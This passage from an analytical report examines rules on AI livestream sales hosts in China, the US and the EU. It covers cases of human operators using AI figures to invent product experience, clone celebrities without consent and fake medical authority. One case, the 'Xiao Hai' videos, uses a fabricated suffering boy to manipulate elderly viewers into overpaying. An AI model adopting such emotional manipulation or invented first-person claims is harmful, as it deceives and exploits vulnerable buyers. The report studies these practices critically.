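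Even an intact embedded label identifies the AI service provider rather than the room operator, who is responsible for the sale. The items Han Kun lists also don't include the name of any real person whose face the host copies.

The duties also apply to services that distribute AI tools. In its survey, Han Kun advises checking, before an app goes on sale, whether it can generate AI content and whether its labels are complete. In September 2026, a year after the measures took effect, reporters for 中国妇女网 still found generation apps that offered to remove watermarks.

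### Is a sales host a companion?

Another set of rules, the Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction, deals with AI that forms emotional ties with its users. Five agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They ban services from encouraging emotional dependence or using emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions. If they covered sales hosts, they would restrict persuasion far more directly than the livestream measures do.

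China's rules on AI companion and emotional interaction services apply to AI services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples. The rules exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction.

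The draft of December 2025, which 贾维恒 and 龙继伟 (2026) of Han Kun discussed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, covered humanlike AI that had any "emotional interaction" with people. A host like Ottilie might have qualified, because its assigned tactic for a sceptical viewer is to show empathy before answering the objection. The final text is narrower because it adds the word "ongoing". In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Han Kun's 段志超 and colleagues (2026) treat continuity as the deciding factor, so that the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single conversation with a customer service bot.

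This test probably excludes most AI sales hosts. A host that only reads a script doesn't interact at all. The skincare version of Ottilie has a personality and answers questions, but an exchange about a face cream lasts a few seconds and has a practical purpose, so it resembles customer service even when the host adds a boyfriend story.

The duties also suit private conversations better than crowded livestreams. A provider must notice when a user shows extreme emotion, respond with comforting words and, if a life is at risk, contact a guardian or emergency contact. A companion app can do this because it has an account and a chat history for each user, but an AI host in a busy livestream receives no messages from most viewers.

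Li Jiaqi's idea of a digital double that keeps followers company overnight is a harder case. It would be designed for companionship, its followers already feel they know Li, and many would return night after night. If it also remembered them and asked how yesterday's job interview went, it would be hard to deny that the interaction was ongoing and emotional. Selling lipstick at the same time wouldn't make it customer service, because the exemption depends on what the service does, whatever its owner calls it.

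The boundary between these cases is uncertain. A regular viewer may feel a lasting attachment to a host that remembers nothing about her. The rules could be read to cover services designed for continuing emotional exchange, or services whose users actually have such an exchange. The first reading is easier for a business to apply and fits a definition that focuses on what the provider offers. The second would protect more people, but it could bring almost any popular host under the rules once it had enough loyal fans.

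A provider covered by the rules must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI and give extra protection to minors and older people. According to Latham & Watkins, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

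Because of this narrow scope, an emotional appeal that contains no false statement could be unlawful in a companion app but lawful in a livestream. 段志超 and colleagues read the ban on manipulated decisions as covering improper steering of purchases, so a companion app would not be allowed to use a lonely person's affection to sell them an overpriced serum. An ordinary sales host is probably exempt from that ban and faces mainly the rules on false claims.

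### The draft rules on digital humans

Draft measures on digital virtual humans would apply to AI hosts much more clearly. The internet regulator published them on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, the legal scholar 陈兵 (2026) was still urging the government on 5 August to bring them into effect soon. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

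The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. Software or a performer may control it. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma, explains that the draft distinguishes service providers, technical supporters and service users. 黄 points out that a brand using a digital human to sell in livestreams would usually be a service user. An agency could be one too. The platform that carries the stream has its own duties.

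The draft would fill several of the gaps in the livestream measures:

- **The vendor.** Companies that supply the models, voices or animation would have their own place in the rules.
- **The copied person.** Using someone's sensitive personal information to build a figure would require that person's separate consent. If the person withdrew it, the figure would have to go.
- **Unattended operation.** Providers and users would need systems for monitoring risks and handling emergencies, with a combination of software and human review.
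- **Sales pressure.** The draft bans using digital humans to maliciously induce people to spend money, whether or not the figure is a companion.

It may also help with outsourced rooms. 陈兵 describes its principle as placing final responsibility on whoever actually controls the figure. Who ran Jisi's host would then matter more than what its contract called the arrangement. But two companies can share control, and the principle alone doesn't specify how a regulator should divide the blame.

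Article 13 of the draft would require providers, users and platforms to display a prominent sign containing the words "digital human" in the area where the figure appears, throughout the service. They would also have to follow the national labelling rules, so the sign would appear in addition to the existing AI label.

The sign would be the same for a figure that runs entirely on software and for one with a performer behind it. A viewer who saw the words "digital human" would know that the face was artificial but not whether a person was choosing the answers, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to trust advice about a serum.

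Ma's main criticism is that the draft imposes similar duties on companies of very different sizes and roles. This is a fair objection to the requirements for staff, monitoring and logs, since small shops gain the most from cheap hosts and can least afford a compliance team. Many of them use a platform's or vendor's tools, though, which could keep the logs for them. The objection is weak for the sign, which costs almost nothing to display.

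The proposed penalties resemble those already in force. CTILS reports fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences.

### Earlier rules that still apply

Several Chinese rules applied to AI hosts before 2026. Trial measures on livestream marketing covered the industry, and Shanghai's market regulator (2023) cited them as a basis for its own guidelines, *上海市网络直播营销活动合规指引*. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required services to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover synthetic faces, voices and virtual people. According to Han Kun's survey, they require a recognisable AI notice where a swapped face or synthetic voice could confuse people. The interim measures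 on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer text, image, audio or video generation to the public. Ethics review rules from spring 2026 could also matter to the largest operators. 段志超 and colleagues think virtual anchors deployed on a large scale might need an expert review if their algorithms can mobilise or steer public opinion.

### Platforms can be stricter

A platform may forbid an AI host that the law allows. Douyin bans fully AI-generated livestreams, so the same labelled host could be acceptable on JD but forbidden on Douyin. Much of the punishment also depends on platform rules, because Article 12 of the livestream measures requires each platform to set out when it will limit a room's traffic, suspend it or close it, and how the operator can appeal.

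TikTok Shop takes another approach in the United States, where it bans AI-generated voices and prerecorded audio from promotional livestreams, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Shop Bans AI Voices, Prerecorded Audio From Promotional Livestreams*. All speech, whether spoken or signed, must be live, and still images may cover no more than half the screen. Sellers who break the rules can lose commissions, content or their accounts.

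Social Media Today quotes a TikTok rule that lists AI-generated voices, alongside recordings and radio, as "non-real-time verbal interaction". That description no longer fits a host like Ottilie, which answered a new question in under two seconds in the laboratory. The ban still applies to Ottilie because the rule explicitly includes AI voices.

China's Article 37 concerns the picture, so it might not cover an AI voice with no face. TikTok Shop's American rule instead restricts the voice, so it might allow an animated figure with a live human voice. Neither rule directly addresses whether software is deciding what to tell the customer.

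### The main rules compared

| Rule | Status | Who is bound | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestream measures, Article 37 | In force since 1 February 2026 | Room operators | Show a continuous AI notice; answer for the figure's violations | For a missing notice, 10,000–100,000 yuan after refusal to correct or in serious cases |
| Livestream measures, Article 34 | In force since 1 February 2026 | Room operators and human hosts | Make no false claims; impersonate nobody | Penalties in unfair competition or advertising law |
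| Livestream measures, Articles 11, 13 and 17 | In force since 1 February 2026 | Platforms | Sort and monitor rooms; prevent AI deception | 10,000–100,000 yuan after refusal to correct or in serious cases |
| Labelling measures, with GB 45438-2025 | In force since 1 September 2025 | AI service providers and platforms | Add or check visible and embedded labels | For room operators, the Article 37 penalty above |
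| Humanlike interaction measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Providers of ongoing emotional interaction; app stores | Identify the service as AI; avoid emotional manipulation | 10,000–100,000 yuan in serious cases or after refusal; up to 200,000 for harm to life or health |
| Digital virtual human measures | Draft; comments closed 6 May 2026 | Providers, technical supporters, users and platforms | Show a "digital human" sign; obtain consent for copied people | Proposed fines on the same scale as the humanlike interaction measures |
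| Douyin's ban | Platform rule | Room operators on Douyin | Run no fully AI-generated livestreams | Douyin's own sanctions |

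## Invented experience, copied faces and false hardship

A viewer who reads an "AI-generated" notice learns that the figure on the screen is not a real person, but can still believe that somebody tested the product, that a famous actress agreed to recommend it, or that a poor student needs the money. Chinese regulators and journalists have documented cases of all three deceptions since 2025. Most involve recorded videos, probably because a video stays online as evidence, while a livestream is lost unless somebody records it.

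### The contact lenses nobody wore

Fang Taozi is the heroine of an AI-generated drama on Douyin about a small-town girl who moves to the city to become a model. The director gave the character freckles and dark circles under the eyes, which made it look less like the standard AI face. Two days after the drama launched in June 2026, the production company opened an account in the character's name and filled it with first-person videos about cooking, exercise and buying flowers. The account now has more than 550,000 followers, according to 凤凰网's *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026).

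The company then made a recorded advertisement for coloured contact lenses, in which Fang Taozi said that it had worn the lenses all day, that they were comfortable, and that their design let you blink without worrying. The video drew more than 70,000 likes. The brand promoted the lenses in its own livestreams as the ones Fang Taozi wears and sold more than 100,000 items, so a claim in a recorded video also helped sell goods live.

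Viewers soon asked how software could know what a lens feels like. The company took the video down in early August, admitted that it hadn't understood the rules on medical devices, and suspended all its commercial work. The market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district opened a case on 11 August. On 13 November it ordered the company to stop the advertising and fined it 68,288 yuan, according to 徐's (2026) report on the published decision, *AI虚拟人“方桃子”称美瞳“戴一天很舒服”，运营方被罚68288元*.

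The regulator found two breaches:

- **False advertising.** The company had invented the effect of using the product.
- **Unreviewed advertising of a medical device.** Coloured lenses belong to Class III, the most strictly regulated class of medical device in China, and the company had no certificate of advertising review.

These breaches are independent. The company would have needed the certificate even if Fang Taozi had only read out the diameter of the lens, and the sentence about wearing the lenses would have been false even with the certificate. Li Haiquan, a Shanghai lawyer, told 凤凰网 that neither breach depends on AI, since a human celebrity who had never worn the lenses would also break the law by saying the same thing. The advertisement would still have been illegal with a human who had worn them, because Chinese advertising law bans endorsers from recommending medical devices, as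 中国妇女网 notes.

The decision is a useful precedent because it shows that a regulator will treat an AI character's "I wore it" as a false claim in its own right. But the regulator imposed a single fine for both breaches, so we can't tell how large the fine would have been for the false claim alone, for example in an advertisement for lipstick.

AI makes it easier to prove that the claim is false. An investigator would have to find out whether a human host wore the lenses that day, but an invented host can't have worn them.

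The fine equals the fee for the advertisement, which the company never received because the order was not completed. If the client had paid, the fine would only have cancelled the fee. If regulators caught half of all such advertisements and always set the fine equal to the fee, a company would still keep half its fees on average. In this case, the bad publicity, which led the company to suspend its advertising business, probably hurt it more than the fine did.

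### Can a figure that uses nothing endorse anything?

Chinese lawyers agree that Fang Taozi should not have said the line. They disagree about whether an invented host may endorse products at all.

Zhi Zhenfeng argues, as described in the previous section, that an endorser must have tried the product, which an invented figure cannot do. If this is right, an invented host could not lawfully endorse a jacket even if everything it said about the jacket were true.

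Li Yunkai, a partner at a Beijing law firm, reads the law differently in 宋 (2026), *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后*. Li says Chinese advertising rules do not require the endorser or performer to be a natural person, so virtual idols and AI characters may appear in advertisements. But Li adds that because such a figure cannot use the product, its advertisements should avoid anything that resembles personal experience. Li also thinks the lens video may have been a hidden advertisement, since it continued the drama's story and viewers could have taken the recommendation for part of the plot.

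Zhu Wei, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, would treat cloned and invented hosts separately. An authorised clone raises no special problem, because the real person can bear the responsibility. For invented hosts, Zhu argues that the rule requiring endorsers to use the product predates such figures, so it can't settle the matter by itself. Zhu considers the Fang Taozi penalty justified because the company advertised a medical device without approval, not because an AI endorsed it.

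The dispute depends on the purpose of the duty to try the product. Zhi treats the duty as a qualification, so a host that cannot try a product cannot endorse it. The duty could also be meant to stop people from lending their reputation to goods they know nothing about. On that reading, an invented host with no reputation poses little of this risk, and a ban on false claims would protect buyers well enough. Fang Taozi weakens this argument, because its 550,000 followers gave it something very like a reputation.

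Zhu's reading also leaves out half of the decision, since the regulator found false advertising as well as the missing certificate. Still, the more permissive view seems easier to apply. Article 37 of the livestream measures lets operators sell through labelled AI figures, and a presenter who sells clothes can hardly avoid recommending them. Zhi could reply that presenting a product is different from endorsing it, but an inspector would then have to distinguish "this coat is warm" from "I recommend this coat". Checking whether each sentence is true and who is liable for it is simpler.

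Despite their disagreement, none of the lawyers would let an invented host make the most harmful kind of claim, that it has used a product. Li Huaisheng, who heads an institute of internet law at Zhu's university, told 中国妇女网 that it may be false advertising whenever a digital human expresses an experience only a real person could have, such as praising how a food tastes.

### Copied faces

A host cloned from a real person without permission misleads viewers about that person. In autumn 2025, fake livestreams used the actress Wen Zhengrong's face to promote products without her consent, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Actress Wen Zhengrong in Livestream Scams* (2025). Another actress, Wu Yue, publicly condemned a clone of her that sold cosmetics with offers such as thirty items for the price of one. The account that used this clone had earlier copied the sports stars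 Deng Yaping and Guo Jingjing. 宋 calls the Wu Yue case a livestream but describes videos, so the format is uncertain.

An AI label would not have corrected the most important false belief in these cases, which is that Wen had agreed to the use of her image. Luo Yonghao's clone was labelled and authorised, so a viewer who sees "AI-generated" beside Wen's face could reasonably conclude that she had licensed her image too.

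The law on consent is now fairly clear. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that bar anyone from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable copy of another person's face or voice without consent. A Beijing lawyer quoted in Chen Xi's *China’s top court sets rules for AI deepfakes to regulate booming short-drama industry* (2026) summed up the standard as "identifiable equals infringement". The same report notes that people could get around this standard by blending several faces or slightly altering a voice until nobody can be sure whose it is.

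Penalties have ranged from fines to detention. In October 2025 the national market regulator announced a 200,000 yuan fine for a company that had imitated a famous host in livestreams and short videos and claimed that an ordinary food had healing effects, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In Datong, police detained a man for using an AI copy of Cheng Liwen, the chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, to sell goods in livestreams, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026).

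National totals give some idea of the scale, but they count different things:

| Announced | What the campaign covered | Accounts | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures in livestream marketing | Over 11,000 | Over 8,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content, including impersonation | 13,421 | Over 543,000 |
| September 2026 | Harmful AI content, from misinformation to violence | 49,000 | Over 5.6 million |

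The November figures come from Digital Policy Alert's record of the internet regulator's action, and the later ones from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) and the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Only the November row is specifically about copied faces in selling, so the table doesn't show that impersonation grew more than fourfold in under a year. Even that row is hard to interpret. A week earlier, a Douyin vice president said Douyin alone had penalised more than 11,000 accounts since October, according to KrASIA's *Douyin cracks down on AI imposters*. Either Douyin accounts for nearly all of the national total or the two counts cover different things.

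These totals are also a poor measure of how many fake hosts remain, since a platform may report a higher number because it is better at finding them or because it has more of them.

### Borrowed authority

Some operators copy people whose jobs suggest they are honest. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025) describes how a Beijing company forged a recorded video of Li Zimeng, a presenter on the state broadcaster CCTV, to sell fish oil. The script claimed that the oil, an ordinary food, could cure headaches, dizziness and numb hands. The market regulator in Haidian district penalised the company under the advertising law. Bird & Bird describe this as Beijing's first case of using AI to forge a public figure's image for false advertising.

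Others invent both the person and their professional authority. 中国妇女网 found many recorded videos in which AI doctors and experts sold remedies for eye disease and grey hair, often promising to cure the problem "at the root". Its reporters used an app that costs 48 yuan a week to generate a medical worker selling a medicated plaster. Within minutes, the app produced a figure in medical clothing who called the plaster extremely effective. The app allowed this although Chinese law bans the use of medical staff's image in commercial advertising.

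Li Xu, a life scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, warns that the worst danger is that patients may stop taking prescribed medicine, which is more serious than buying a useless product. A heart patient might do this after coming to believe that a remedy dissolves "rubbish" in the blood vessels. The label can help only if the patient also concludes that no doctor backs the advice.

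The regulator has sometimes punished invented authority severely. One company ran unapproved advertisements for a medical device, featuring AI-made "inheritors" of a thousand-year-old remedy of the Miao, an ethnic group in southern China. One was supposedly a 56th-generation inheritor. Bird & Bird report a fine of 1.2 million yuan, more than 17 times the fine in the Fang Taozi case. They don't specify whether the advertisements were live or recorded, or how much of the fine was for the AI figures.

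### One last order

Xiao Hai is a teenage boy with a gentle face who lives with his father and has no mother at home. He calls his viewers "aunties and mums". In one video his classmates have bullied him, in another his father is in hospital, and in many he is losing a sales contest at school. He weeps, takes out a bottle of cooking oil and begs for help because he is one or two orders short.

Xiao Hai is an AI character that many unconnected accounts use in recorded short videos. *卖惨博同情、高价带货，批量“AI小海”正收割“姨姨妈妈”们* (齐, 2026), a Beijing News investigation, found the same face and nearly the same stories on accounts from Liaoning, Fujian and Hebei. Videos on the topic had 600 million views on one platform. Most commenters seemed to be in their sixties or seventies. One, calling herself "mum", wrote that she was ordering four and would love her son forever.

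A 79-year-old woman who lives alone and cannot read took the character's videos as a personal invitation to see the apricot blossom in Yuncheng, over 2,700 kilometres from her home in Urumqi. She boarded a train without telling her family. A railway police officer explained that the boy was not real and the videos were addressed to everyone, and her children brought her home.

The business depends on high prices. One brand of perilla seed oil cost 99 yuan for two bottles through Xiao Hai's links and 60 to 70 yuan elsewhere. The brand offered sellers a commission of 52%, or about 51 yuan per order. An operator who makes money teaching the method, and so has a reason to exaggerate, told 齐 that earning 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a day counts as a low income. At 51 yuan per order, that would take about 40 to 60 orders a day, but some of the accounts had sold only a few dozen items in total.

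Sympathy sells because it changes what the customer thinks she is buying. Suppose a bottle of oil is worth 65 yuan to her and she pays 99. She is overpaying for the oil, but if she believes the other 34 yuan helps a struggling boy, she may consider it money well spent. A cheaper shop is no use to her because it doesn't help the boy. *从假靳东到AI小海* (盐盐, 2026) makes the same point about buyers who don't compare prices. Because the lie is about the boy, an accurate description of the oil would not expose it.

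Unlike a general appeal for help, the "last order" claim makes each viewer believe that the outcome depends on her. In a recorded video, the claim becomes false even within the story, because the boy still needs one more order after a thousand people have bought.

Ge Yiran, a clinical psychologist interviewed by 齐, says the character appeals to older women's protective feelings and to their wish to be needed again after retirement, bereavement or children leaving home. Ge adds that frequent, immediate responses make the affection seem sincere. This suggests a live Xiao Hai could be more persuasive than the recorded one, because it could thank a viewer by name seconds after she placed her order.

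The case is also the clearest evidence that a label may not be enough. Most of the videos carried a notice that AI had generated them, and some accounts described the boy as a digital human and advised viewers to be rational, but the orders continued. Ge says that some older people don't know what AI is, while others refuse to accept the truth even from their families. Nobody can say how many viewers the notices put off, because there is no comparison group.

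Removing the accounts doesn't seem to stop it for long, either. Xiao Hai began as the son of another AI character, Wang Jianguo, a well-dressed widower type who called viewers "sister" and asked them to help pay for the boy's education. When platforms closed some of Wang's accounts, operators promoted the son. 小免惠子 (2026) reports in *AI流水线产出的阳光男孩儿，却成了欺骗无数老奶的好孙贼？* that Xiao Hai's operators stopped posting and deleted their videos after the press reports in October 2026. They could make a new face in minutes. 齐's test video took a little over ten minutes to make, and in one day it drew more than 4,000 views and 60 followers before 齐 removed it.

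The law covers false hardship less directly than false product claims. Article 34 of the livestream measures lists claims about things such as quality, sales and awards. It doesn't list personal stories such as a sad childhood, though its paragraph on false commercial information made with AI might cover them. Li Song, a lawyer in Hebei, told 齐 that buyers could cancel their purchases because the operator had deceived them, and that a systematic scheme could be criminal fraud if the sums were large enough. But few people will go to court over 34 yuan, and Ge notes that many victims are too ashamed to say what happened.

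### American rules on testimonials

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials fits Fang Taozi's sentence more precisely than any Chinese provision does. It bars businesses from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether that person used the product, or what their experience was. FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) includes the rule's text as an attachment. An invented host that says "I wore these all day" misrepresents all three. The rule's definition of a testimonial includes spoken statements and demonstrations, so it seems to cover livestreams.

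The FTC's fake review rule took effect on 21 October 2024. It was still in force in October 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that the FTC first acted to enforce the rule in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. The maximum penalty for one violation is roughly five times the Fang Taozi fine, which was worth about $10,000.

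A business that writes or creates a false testimonial is liable regardless of what it knew. A business that only spreads a testimonial about its own products is liable if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. A merchant that chose an invented host from a menu would have difficulty claiming that it did not know.

The weak point is the definition of a consumer testimonial, which covers a message only if consumers are likely to believe that it reflects a real customer's opinions or experience. An operator could argue that nobody believes this about a host with a large AI label. The argument isn't absurd, but Xiao Hai's customers are a good reason to doubt it. The Chinese decision, as published, has no such condition and treats the invented experience as false.

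The American rule also wouldn't cover most of Xiao Hai's act, because poverty and losing a contest are not experiences with the product, cooking oil. General law against deceptive selling would have to cover those claims. Platforms may also get new duties. In September 2026 the Commission asked for comments on whether to regulate platforms whose advertising systems help impersonation scams reach consumers (McDermott, 2026, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*).

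### Which sentences an AI host may say

These cases suggest testing each first-person sentence by asking what would have to be true of the speaker for the sentence to be true. An operator can apply this test to a script, and an inspector to a recording, without knowing anyone's intentions.

An AI host may say a sentence if product data and working software are enough to make it true. For example, it may say "I can compare the two sizes" if its software can compare sizes. Harmless enthusiasm, such as "I'm excited to show you this coat", is also acceptable, because no sensible buyer would treat it as evidence about the coat.

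If a claim depends on a body, a past or a qualification that a real person has, the AI host should name that person and speak in the third person. The operator should have the person's consent and a record of what they did, and the host should mention any payment. This also applies to authorised clones, because buyers can't tell whether a clone's "I" means the software, the celebrity or the scriptwriter.

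The operator should ban personal claims that aren't true of any real person, even if they carry a label. These include the claims about Fang Taozi's lenses, the boyfriend who supposedly bought Ottilie its face cream, and all of Xiao Hai's misfortunes.

| Sample line | Verdict | Reason or repair |
|---|---|---|
| "I can check the size chart for you." | Allowed | The software must really check it |
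| "I wore these lenses all day and they were comfortable." (invented host) | Banned | Nobody wore them; in China, a human wearer couldn't endorse a medical device either |
| "I've used this razor every morning since spring." (authorised clone of a singer) | Needs a named human source | "The singer has used this razor since spring, and the maker pays him", if he confirms it |
| "As a doctor, I recommend this plaster." | Banned | The host has no qualification, and Chinese law bars doctors from such advertising |
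| "I'm one order short. Please help me." | Banned | The host has no contest to win and no need of help |

Operators will try to get round the test, most easily by changing the pronoun. "We all love how soft this is" makes the same kind of claim as "I love how soft this is", so a real colleague must have touched the product. Similarly, an operator needs real reviews to support "Our customers find it comfortable".

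Fiction is harder to judge. On Twitch, Ottilie plays an employee whose boss renames products in the middle of the night. This is false, but it gives nobody a reason to buy, and banning it would make AI hosts duller without protecting anyone. The boss's threat to sell Ottilie to the company next door is closer to false hardship. It is acceptable as a joke, but if Ottilie added that ten more orders would save its job, it would be asking for the same kind of help as Xiao Hai.

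Honest merchants would probably lose little under the test. In Hu and Ma's experiments, sensory language from an AI-backed host lowered people's intention to buy, so a host that stops claiming to feel things might sell more. Merchants who rely on invented suffering would lose a great deal, because without the boy they would be charging 99 yuan for oil that people can buy elsewhere for 65.

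## Telling viewers that the host is AI

China requires room operators to tell viewers that an AI host is AI-generated, and similar requirements took effect in New York and the European Union in the summer of 2026. Such a notice may inform viewers but also put them off, and merchants who expect it to reduce sales will want to make it as inconspicuous as possible. The best-known evidence of lost sales comes from telephone selling, where customers bought about 80% less if they were first told that the caller was a chatbot.

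### A sales call from a chatbot

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive tightly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the paper's publisher, INFORMS. Some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot, some heard it at the beginning, and others later.

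When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers did and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut the purchase rate by about 80%. So if 10 in 100 customers would buy from a proficient worker, about 10 would buy from the chatbot if they weren't told, two if they were, and two or three would buy from an inexperienced worker.

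Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy. The researchers attribute this to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was just as competent either way. That explanation is convincing for knowledge but less so for empathy, because a customer who wants a sympathetic adviser and buys less on learning that there isn't one is correcting a mistaken belief.

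Customers reacted less strongly to the disclosure if they had experience of AI or were told late. Late disclosure suits the seller and is nearly useless to the customer because the customer has already listened to the pitch as if a person were giving it.

### Why a livestream should lose fewer sales

A notice can directly change the behaviour only of viewers who took the host for a person and who notice the correction. If those viewers normally buy as much as everyone else, the loss is roughly:

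loss of sales = share of viewers who are mistaken × share of them who notice × drop in their buying

On the phone, nearly all customers probably would have taken the convincing voice for a human, and nearly all probably heard the announcement, because it came first. Suppose that in a livestream 40% of viewers think the host is human, half of them notice the label, and those who notice buy 80% less. Sales then fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%. With a cartoon host that fools only 5% of viewers, they fall by 2%. These shares are invented, but they show how the same distrust of machines could cause a huge loss in one setting and almost none in another.

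The third number is probably smaller in a livestream too. The company phoned its customers about a financial product, but a livestream shopper can look at the jacket, read other viewers' comments and send the jacket back. Also, many more people have talked to an AI since 2019.

Evidence from earlier sections is consistent with a notice reducing sales only slightly, though none of it isolates the notice's effect. The grocer's cartoon-like AI host matched human hosts once it could answer questions, and Luo Yonghao's clone sold heavily despite its label. But Hu and Ma's results on sensory language suggest that a notice may reduce sales most when the host claims to feel things.

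No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the notice that the host is AI in a sales livestream and measured the effect on orders. *From Avatars to Algorithms* recommends telling viewers whether software or a person operates the host, to keep their trust. But it also says that most studies overlook transparency, so the recommendation has little research behind it.

Future experiments will also need to check that people saw the notice. Only nine of the review's 41 studies report a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the researchers had changed. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a notice had no effect on sales because viewers didn't mind that the host was AI or because they never read it.

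A Chinese platform can't lawfully run an AI-hosted stream without a notice, but it could test different notices by randomly assigning streams a small or large one, with shorter or fuller wording. It could then ask some viewers whether the host was a person, and count the orders that buyers keep. If fewer viewers mistook the host for a person when the notice was larger, and buyers kept as many orders, merchants would have little reason to resist the larger notice.

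### What hiding the notice is worth

Fox School's *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*, an article from Xueming Luo's own university, has the merchant's temptation in its title. For the small shop in the section on sales, an AI host took 30 orders in an ordinary hour and earned 330 yuan, while a human host earned 280. This is what a notice would do to those earnings:

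| Orders lost to the notice | AI host's hourly profit | Gain from hiding the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 323 yuan | about 7 yuan |
| 16% | about 272 yuan | about 58 yuan |
| 80% | 42 yuan | 288 yuan |

If the notice reduces orders by more than about 14%, the human host is more profitable in that hour. The merchant then has to hide the notice, hire a person or accept a lower profit. If the notice reduces orders by only 2%, the merchant has little reason to hide it.

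Few operators will need to remove the AI notice to protect their sales. They could keep most of their sales by putting the notice in pale grey text in a corner, or by often covering it with a coupon banner, and still show an inspector that it exists. A rule that only requires a notice is therefore too lenient, because the notice's design affects whether viewers see it.

### Four things a viewer might want to know

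"This host is AI" can mean several things, and a shopper may care about some of them more than others:

- Software generates the figure on the screen.
- Software writes the replies.
- The host works for the seller.
- The host has not used the product.

The first two often differ, as when a performer speaks through an artificial face or a person on camera reads out a language model's answers. The third matters when a host sounds like a friend or an independent reviewer, and the fourth matters when it recommends a face cream.

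Article 37 of China's livestream measures requires operators to keep reminding consumers that the image or video of the figure is AI-generated. This notice covers only the figure, so viewers can't tell from it with certainty who chose the words.

Article 26 of the same order partly covers the third. It requires the operator to show the actual seller's name, address and contact details throughout the stream, or a link to them. The link must lead directly to the full information, and the operator may not make viewers follow the account first. An operator that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 10,000 yuan, unless another law sets a different penalty. But these details don't connect the seller to the host's opinions, so a shopper could read them and still think that the friendly woman with dry skin was giving her own view.

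The required notice doesn't cover the fourth. A ban on invented experience, discussed in the previous section, deals with hosts that say "I wore it". A notice could also help with hosts that never claim to have worn a product but let viewers assume they have.

### The European Union's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a law postponing other parts of the Act kept that date. The law's only extension to Article 50 was for the embedded labels that older generative systems must add, and it ended on 2 December.

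Two duties in the article affect sales hosts. The provider, usually the vendor, must design an interactive system so that people know they are dealing with AI. The deployer, usually the room operator, must label a deep fake. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the figure in a deep fake only has to resemble somebody who could exist, not a real, identifiable person.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, make it fairly clear that these obligations cover realistic sales hosts. Creative works may use a lighter form of disclosure, but the guidelines exclude from this option a teleshopping-style video of simulated people using a product and a synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product. They also count a face as deceptive even if it would fool only part of the likely audience, such as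 older viewers.

It is harder to tell whether cartoon hosts count as deep fakes. The Commission cites talking mice in a cheese advertisement as an example of what is not a deep fake. An animated woman such as Ottilie falls somewhere between the mice and a realistic face. If she isn't a deep fake, the duty on interactive systems still protects viewers who type a question, but perhaps not those who only watch.

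The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out where the public, including children and older people, can use the system. This narrow reading is sensible even for a cartoon host, which a vendor might argue is obviously software, because seeing that a face is drawn doesn't tell viewers whether a person is speaking behind it.

Under the same guidelines, an operator can't omit the notice merely because a member of staff could step in. It can do so only if staff properly review the replies and send them as the viewer's main contact. A vendor that says its team is involved in every exchange would have to show what the team does.

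The EU's rules cover more of the four facts than China's notice does. They cover the figure if it is realistic, and the replies for people who interact with the host. AI agents that act for somebody, such as by making purchases or concluding contracts, must also disclose whom they act for. A host might count as such an agent if it takes orders, but probably not if it only talks. Article 50 doesn't require a host to disclose that it hasn't used the product.

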